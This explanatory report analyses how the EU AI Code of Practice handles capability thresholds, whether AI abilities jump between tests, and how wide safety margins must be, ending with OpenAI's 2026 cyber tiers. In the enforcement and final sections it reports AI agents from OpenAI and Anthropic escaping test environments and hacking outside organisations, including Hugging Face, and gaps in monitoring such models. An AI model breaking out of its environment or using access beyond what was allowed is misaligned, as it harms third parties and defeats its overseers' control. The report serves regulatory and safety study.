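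The company may continue developing the model, release it or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2). If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. These include adding safeguards, repeating the assessment and, where necessary, withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A model can fail this assessment several times and still reach the market if the company finds safeguards that it considers sufficient.

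The company then explains its decision in a Model Report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced that decision. The report includes all relevant test results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test (Measure 7.3). Random selection makes it harder for the company to show the AI Office only reassuring examples.

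The Code sets the following deadlines for this and related duties.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the safety framework | Two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model |
| Give the AI Office the framework or a revision | Five business days after approval |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
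| Update the report for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after learning of the model's involvement |

The procedure does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A company can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must immediately send an interim report with its justification. But the full test results may arrive three weeks after customers have started using the model. If the company has misjudged a leap in ability, the AI Office will probably discover this only after the model is on the market.

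### The exemption for similar models

Developers release many models that differ little from earlier ones, and repeating every check for each would be wasteful. Samwald and colleagues therefore reduce some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if it meets these conditions:

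- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for instance in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

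A qualifying model needs no independent external evaluation, and the company need not give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company is also excused from the six-monthly report updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped.

The exemption is sensible for a model that is slower, smaller or only slightly changed. It is weak because it relies on quick tests to show that nothing important has changed, and equal scores near the top of a benchmark could hide a large difference in ability. The third condition is meant to catch this, but it depends on what the company knows or could reasonably foresee, and the exemption removes the outside testers who might have told the company more.

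Models from before July 2025 can also serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. The text is unclear on whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor gains could add up to a major one without any step triggering outside tests.

### Provisions for surprises

Several provisions are meant to keep the procedure useful when a model turns out differently from what its developer expected.

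**Open-ended testing.** The tests for each risk must include some open-ended exploration of the model for unexpected behaviour and new abilities (Measure 3.2). The company chooses how much to do. Because the duty applies to each risk on the company's list, testers looking into cyberattacks should find unexpected ways of attacking a network. But the company may still miss a danger outside the list, unless someone reports it to the people who write the list.

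For each risk with tiers, the company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached (Measure 1.1). It must explain its assumptions, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office can then recognise a leap by comparing the forecast with what happens. If a company expected to reach the next cyber tier in two years and reaches it in four months, its understanding of the technology was wrong, and its safety margin probably was too. But a company can avoid missing its forecast by giving a very wide range, and there is no penalty for a wrong forecast.

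A company must update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a risk no longer holds (Measure 7.6). For example, the company might have written that the model's cyber risk is acceptable as long as nobody connects the model to automatic network-scanning tools, and somebody then does. Other grounds include a serious incident with a similar model, extra computing power that makes the model more capable in use, and evidence that test results no longer reflect real conditions.

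This last example directly addresses the worry about old tests, because a company that learns its tests have become misleading may not keep relying on them. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time to finish. The company also writes the list of conditions and has to include only those it can reasonably foresee.

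**Monitoring after release.** The company must collect information about what the model can do and how people use it (Measure 3.5). It can choose among methods such as rewards for reporting flaws, user feedback and searches of public forums, but it must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The company still sets the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. Even so, this is probably the strongest provision, because it is the only one under which people outside the company can find a danger and publish it.

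The company must review its framework at least every 12 months to check whether it suits the models the company has and those it expects over the next 12 months (Measure 1.3). It must also record any failures to follow the framework. A review is due earlier if the company has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed materially different abilities. Early reviews matter more than annual ones for a technology that can change a great deal in a year, and the company is usually the first to judge whether an early review is due.

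In a recital (an introductory statement of principle) on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that precaution is important where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and that they should extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. This should stop a company from leaving a risk off its list merely because the evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't require the company to prove a model safe before releasing it. The recital applies extrapolation to identifying risks, while Measure 4.1 covers the decision about whether those risks are acceptable.

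Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" appear in nearly all of these provisions. They give companies a lot of discretion, but they also keep the Code from going out of date as quickly as a list of named tests would. A test that was state of the art in July 2025 may no longer be a year later, and a signatory would then have to replace it even if the Code stayed the same. Samwald and colleagues add that every measure should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This gives the AI Office grounds to object when a company follows a measure's wording but not its purpose, though the Office needs people who can tell when the state of the art has changed.

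The chairs were worried about this. In July 2025 they wrote that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for its supervision. They wanted a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 staff. There has been some progress since. In November 2026 the AI Office presented an advisory body with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

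### Enforcement up to December 2026

The legal duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and, in extreme cases, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Inadequate safety precautions can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

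The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is more credible because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties under the Act.

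News reports say the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, it asked them about copyright and training data. The Commission sent separate requests about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and did not at first name the recipients. In October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa and other news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies it had asked for information.

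OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026).

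In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that unnamed people expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone, and its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These cases may settle how early in a model's development the law applies. The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Code covers development, but it is a voluntary way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the exemptions are broad,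 a model could make a dangerous leap inside a company's own systems before any enforceable duty applies.

The Commission is also trying to rely less on companies' reports. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify companies' claims about test results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

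None of the questions reported so far covers how a company chose its tiers or why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. The additional questions to developers of the most advanced models may do so, but the Commission has not published them. Official guidance has also focused on other matters. Virkkunen has mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). At a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office explained to signatories how data on actual use can supplement pre-release tests. It also told them that clauses allowing a company to take more risk because of its competitors should apply only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

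The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is the most detailed interpretation to date. It covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published anything comparable on Commitment 4, which contains the rules on tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed, so developers still have to work out for themselves what kind of justification the AI Office would accept.

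## Whether the technology really advances in leaps

The argument that thresholds become a formality assumes that AI's abilities can jump past a limit between two checks. Other technologies give some idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including explosives, bridges and chess programs. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above an extrapolation of the earlier trend, and measures it in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

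The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand out. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Because the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

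Nuclear weapons were one of the ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace suggests several possible reasons: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

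Steady progress can also produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but planes could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a modified bomber crossed it at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Although planes had been improving gradually, AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. A similar jump came with intercontinental missiles in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted it.

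### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models improve in leaps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP.

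Wei and colleagues also describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers thought the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later succeeded, so the developers had misjudged what success would take.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage caused by all-or-nothing scoring, such as accepting only an exact match. Smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word), improve along a predictable curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a model's underlying score z rises gradually with its scale s, for instance as z = a log s + b. If the test records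 a pass only when z is above a cut-off, the result jumps from 0 to 1 while z keeps rising gradually.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide small gains that compound, and on six tasks they found that models' predictions improved while their test scores stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on tests where the model just chooses between given answers, which a lack of partial credit does not explain. They added that tracking the improvement in predictions did not let them forecast when test scores would jump.

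Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports models' results on two multiple-choice exams, scored by the probability a model gave to the right answer and by the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures are continuous, but they improved abruptly once a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level.

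*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to do addition in runs that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers recorded each model's worst error on any single token. Although this measure is continuous, the runs still fell into separate clusters of success and failure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten versions of each of five small models. Some abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for that task, and chance affected when this happened.

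The largest of those five models had 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the result may not apply to the most capable models. If it does, a smooth average over many training runs would give a developer only limited reassurance, because a company can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once, and that one run may succeed at a task where the average run fails.

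### Predicting an ability before it appears

The Code requires developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims that such forecasts are possible for some abilities of small models. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in a text. A component that attends to the previous token forms first. The models developed this component in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training.

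Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring induction, so every warning was false. A combined signal, based on more of the mechanism behind induction, removed the false alarms.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint that limits its claim to small models and named abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Planning a cyberattack draws on many abilities, and nobody has published a comparable list of precursors for it. A warning during training would also help only if the developer was looking for it and prepared to stop.

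### Why gradual improvement can produce a sudden ability

For tasks with many steps, both sides of the emergence dispute can be right. In the ten-step test described earlier, steady gains per step looked like a breakthrough, and the effect is stronger over 50 steps. On the same assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰, which is about 0.5% when p is 90% and about 60% when p is 99%.

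| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before an error | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 18 | 7.7% |
| 97% | 25 | 21.8% |
| 98% | 31 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 39 | 60.5% |

The average run gets a little over four times as far in the bottom row as in the top row, but the chance of finishing is more than a hundred times higher. Counting only finished tasks is a valid way to score, because someone who wants the finished product has no use for the first 39 steps alone.

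For small per-step error rates, the chance of completing a task of n steps is roughly e^(−n × error rate). This chance is one half when the error rate is about 0.69/n, so halving a model's error rate doubles the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing.

Some real models can detect a mistake and try again. If a model is 90% reliable at each step, and software for checking its work lets it detect every failed step and make one more independent attempt, its reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%. Its chance of finishing a 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to 60%, with no change to the model itself.

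Steps are also rarely equally hard. A model that gets each of 49 steps right 99.9% of the time, and the one remaining step right only 5% of the time, will complete the task in about 4.8% of its attempts. If it learns to get the difficult step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 86%. So a real jump in one narrow skill, like those in the experiments on small models, could enable a model to complete a whole task that otherwise depends on skills it has had for some time.

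### A steady index and two abrupt tests

The research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 tests into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch projected a best score of 165.3 for early September 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, so a new leading model would have needed to score about 171 to look like a leap.

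However, the longer trend has a break. Before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, models improved by only about 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the best-fitting curve for three of four measures jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times faster than before. On Epoch's fitted lines for the index, the jump in September 2024 was about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

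AI Impacts would not have counted that as a discontinuity, since it ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Its standard is too high for this question, because a company that updates its assessments every six months could be unprepared for a jump equal to nine months of progress. The change of pace mattered more than the jump in the long run. If the old trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144 instead of 162, and the faster pace accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Such a change is also hard to date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with rates of about 8 points a year before and 15 after.

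A smooth index also doesn't rule out leaps in particular abilities. For its mathematics index, one of the four measures, Epoch assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a indicates how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As a(θ − b) rises from −3 to 3, the chance of a right answer rises from about 5% to 95%. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, the total score will rise sharply when models reach that level. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty smooths out these jumps, but a risk tier usually covers one kind of ability. Epoch also warns that the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, an unusual programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

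*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test on which AI scores have risen sharply. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Players who need fewer moves score higher. People can solve all the games. In March 2026, the most advanced AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Other models scored in between, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%.

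Astra also achieved 99.9%, but with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, criticises the widespread comparison of that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The article acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Even on the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed it, so a score can leap without any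 change in the model.

ARC Prize used the standard harness for both scores, so the harness does not explain the rise from below 1% to 62.7%. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to grasp its rules and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. Understanding the rules seems to be the hard step, with efficient play following from it. Practice may also have contributed to the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a suspicion that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on many tasks resembling the earlier versions of the test. The test's designers tried to prevent this by keeping the scored games private and unlike the public ones. The games also have fixed rules and definite solutions, so a leap on them does not show an equal leap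 in less orderly work.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, are closer to the dangers that risk tiers cover. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never took over the whole network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, only 38% more, but it was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

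The formula for the 50-step task gives a rough estimate of how much the model had to improve. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first error, raising the average from 16 steps to 22 would require reliability per step to rise from about 95.4% to 97.6%, roughly halving the error rate. The share of attempts that completed all 32 steps would then have risen from 22% to 46%. AISI observed 0% and 30%, so the later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones.

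With only ten attempts per model, the difference could have been luck. If two equally capable models had completed the attack three times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have had all three successes about 10% of the time. Further tests made luck a less likely explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that ability can jump without a new model release.

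AISI also uses a separate set of shorter cyber challenges to track the length of tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one, and a regulator would have had the same difficulty.

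### Tiers defined by a whole harmful task

The evidence for leaps is strongest for the tasks models can complete from start to finish. Leaps in underlying ability also happen, but the clearest examples are in small models, and the broad index shows a modest jump followed by a steady climb at a faster rate than before. None of these tests shows a leap in harm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

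A capability threshold based on complete tasks, such as METR's eight-hour hacking challenges, comes closer to measuring real harm than a test of separate skills, but the results reveal little about a model's progress until it is nearly good enough to finish the tasks. Suppose a limit applies when a model finishes a 50-step task half the time, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last. With error rates of 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% per step, four successive models would finish 1.5%, 13%, 36% and 60% of their attempts. The first model would probably fail all of its first ten trials, and its developer could easily believe that the limit was far away.

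Attackers who can try repeatedly may cause harm before a model becomes reliable. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would have an even chance of at least one success after about 138 independent attempts. If failed attempts take little money or effort and nobody notices them, as might be true of automated attacks on many poorly protected networks, the harm could begin while the test score is still close to zero and then grow more gradually than the score. The leap in harm would be sharper for an attack that someone can try only once, because the attacker needs a reliable model.

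Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than recording only whether a model finishes the whole task. AISI reports the average number completed, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each. The Oxford memo on risk tiers similarly proposes defining lower tiers by the partial occurrence of a harmful scenario. Developers could use such results to estimate when a model will complete the whole task, but small measurement errors would greatly change the estimate. If testers measured reliability at 98% per step, give or take one percentage point, the predicted chance of finishing 50 steps would range from 22% to 60%.

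A limit based on steps also has a drawback. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps on AISI's network still has not taken it over, and if the last step is the hard one, it may not do so for several generations. A developer that applied its strictest precautions at that point would be guarding against an attack the model could not yet carry out. Waiting for the first full success, however, might leave only one model release between a score of zero and a serious danger.

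## Crossing a threshold between two checks

A developer learns what its models can do only when it tests them, and it needs time to put safeguards in place after a worrying result. Its models keep improving between tests and while it prepares the safeguards, so the safety margin has to be wide enough that the models do not reach the limit before the safeguards are ready.

### How wide the margin must be

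Suppose the longest hacking task that a developer's models can complete doubles every D months. The developer tests its best model today and will test again in T months. If the second test shows that the developer needs stronger safeguards, preparing them will take another L months. If the longest task that today's best model can complete has length A, the longest will have grown to A × 2^((T+L)/D) by the time the safeguards are ready. The developer can therefore wait for the next test only if A is below the limit for its current safeguards divided by 2^((T+L)/D). Otherwise, it must start work on the stronger safeguards now.

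With six months between tests and six months to prepare safeguards, T + L is 12 months. If ability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, so the developer must act at one-eighth of the limit. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3, so the developer must act at about 30% of the limit. The cyber limit in METR's sample framework is challenges that take a human expert eight hours. The developer would therefore have to act when ability reaches one-hour challenges in the first case and challenges of about two and a half hours in the second.

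The most relevant estimates of D come from AISI. They are based on how long tasks take people, not on the damage a model could do. The table shows how far below the limit a developer must act.

| Ability doubles every | T + L = 12 months | T + L = 6 months | T + L = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
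| 4 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A developer that relied on AISI's November estimate would have chosen a factor of 2.8 for a 12-month margin. At the pace AISI estimated three months later, that margin would have lasted about seven months. These factors cover only growth, but under the Code, the margin should also allow for tests that miss abilities and safeguards that fail. If the true ability might be twice what testers measured, the factor doubles.

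The rule works only for a measure that can keep doubling, such as task length, and a percentage score cannot double once it passes 50%. OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer that tracked only perplexity could have missed much of the acceleration that came with reasoning models.

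### Jumps and changes of pace

The formula assumes steady growth, but a jump larger than the margin can take a model from well below the action level to above the limit between two tests. Nobody has measured how often such jumps happen. If, for illustration, they came at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, within a year and about 92% within five years. Fewer jumps would exceed a wider margin, but how many fewer depends on how large jumps tend to be, which is also unknown.

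Testing more often would shorten the time a developer spends unprotected after one of these jumps, though it would not prevent them. A jump at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between two tests, so the safeguards are ready T/2 + L months later, where T is the number of months between tests and L is the number of months needed to prepare the safeguards. With six-monthly tests and six months of preparation, the average delay is nine months. Monthly tests reduce it only to six and a half. If the safeguards already exist and the developer only has to switch them on, the average delay is three months with six-monthly tests and about two weeks with monthly tests.

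The jump Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived equalled about nine months of progress at the old pace. It would have used up three-quarters of a margin meant to last 12 months, and the faster growth that followed would have used the rest in about six weeks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a tier for a much larger change of pace. A model can count as "Critical" for self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. If a four-month doubling time shrank by the same factor, there would be 15 doublings in 12 months, and a developer that needed those 12 months for testing and preparation would have to act at about one part in 33,000 of the limit. To act at one-eighth of the limit instead, it would have to finish both in about ten weeks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),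 OpenAI judged that its newest model had not reached even the lower of its two self-improvement tiers.

### How developers have set their tests and buffers

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The company aimed to set its warning signs about a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that passed a warning sign just after one test could therefore be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level by the next. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would leave only about two months to build safeguards.

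But Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. A developer that actually stops improving its models after a bad result needs a margin only for T, the time between tests, because its models do not become more capable while it prepares the safeguards. If T is six months and ability doubles every four months, the margin falls from a factor of 8 to 2.8.

By March 2025, Anthropic's policy required a written case that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, as MIRI quotes it. MIRI also notes that Anthropic had removed a promise to plan its finances so it could afford a pause. The company dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, so its margin below the threshold now also has to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards.

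OpenAI ties its tests to releases instead of dates. Its 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, major changes in how customers can use a model, and small updates that turn out unexpectedly strong. OpenAI also tests a model at a chosen point during training if it forecasts that the model could cause severe harm before release. So T is short when OpenAI releases models often, but if its forecasts are wrong, a model can improve for a long time in training without a formal assessment.

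The main text of the framework gives no numerical buffer. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly uses early-warning tests and says it applies precautions before a model reaches a critical capability level. In April 2026 it introduced another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk.

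These policies all depend on how quickly a company can build safeguards. MIRI argues that the companies make questionable assumptions about their ability to produce working safeguards for complex AI agents within months or years.

### Forecasts of the next tier

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast catastrophic risks as well as track them. The 2025 version includes a forecast that outsiders can check. OpenAI, which then had no models at the Critical level in any category, expected to update the framework again before it had one.

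OpenAI did not substantially revise its Critical threshold for cybersecurity before a model reached it. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still only promised a revision. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under essentially the definition it had published in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, had remarked that the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high", but a model reached it within 17 months of the definition's publication.

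OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites biology as a case where the company anticipated a crossing: in June 2025, as its models approached the lower of its two biological tiers, it set out how it would strengthen safeguards and testing. AISI's two trends for cyber ability, the closest thing to an independent forecast, both underestimated the pace of progress. The record is too short to prove a bias, but the errors in cyber were all in the dangerous direction.

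### OpenAI's cyber tiers in 2026

OpenAI has two capability tiers for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. A High model requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also requires safeguards against severe harm during development, and under the 2025 framework OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

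This also tests the Code's method. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's AI law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution |
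| July–August | Paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with restricted cyber functions |

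OpenAI had useful safeguards before August, though they mainly protected against misuse by customers. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had strengthened them with each launch since February. It trained models to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers to detect misuse, and investigated suspicious accounts afterwards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, it added detectors that inspect a model's internal activity.

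The larger gap was inside OpenAI. The company says its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had not covered every training run or other activity in which a model used tools. After the July break-in, it expanded monitoring and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and strengthened protection of the model's weights.

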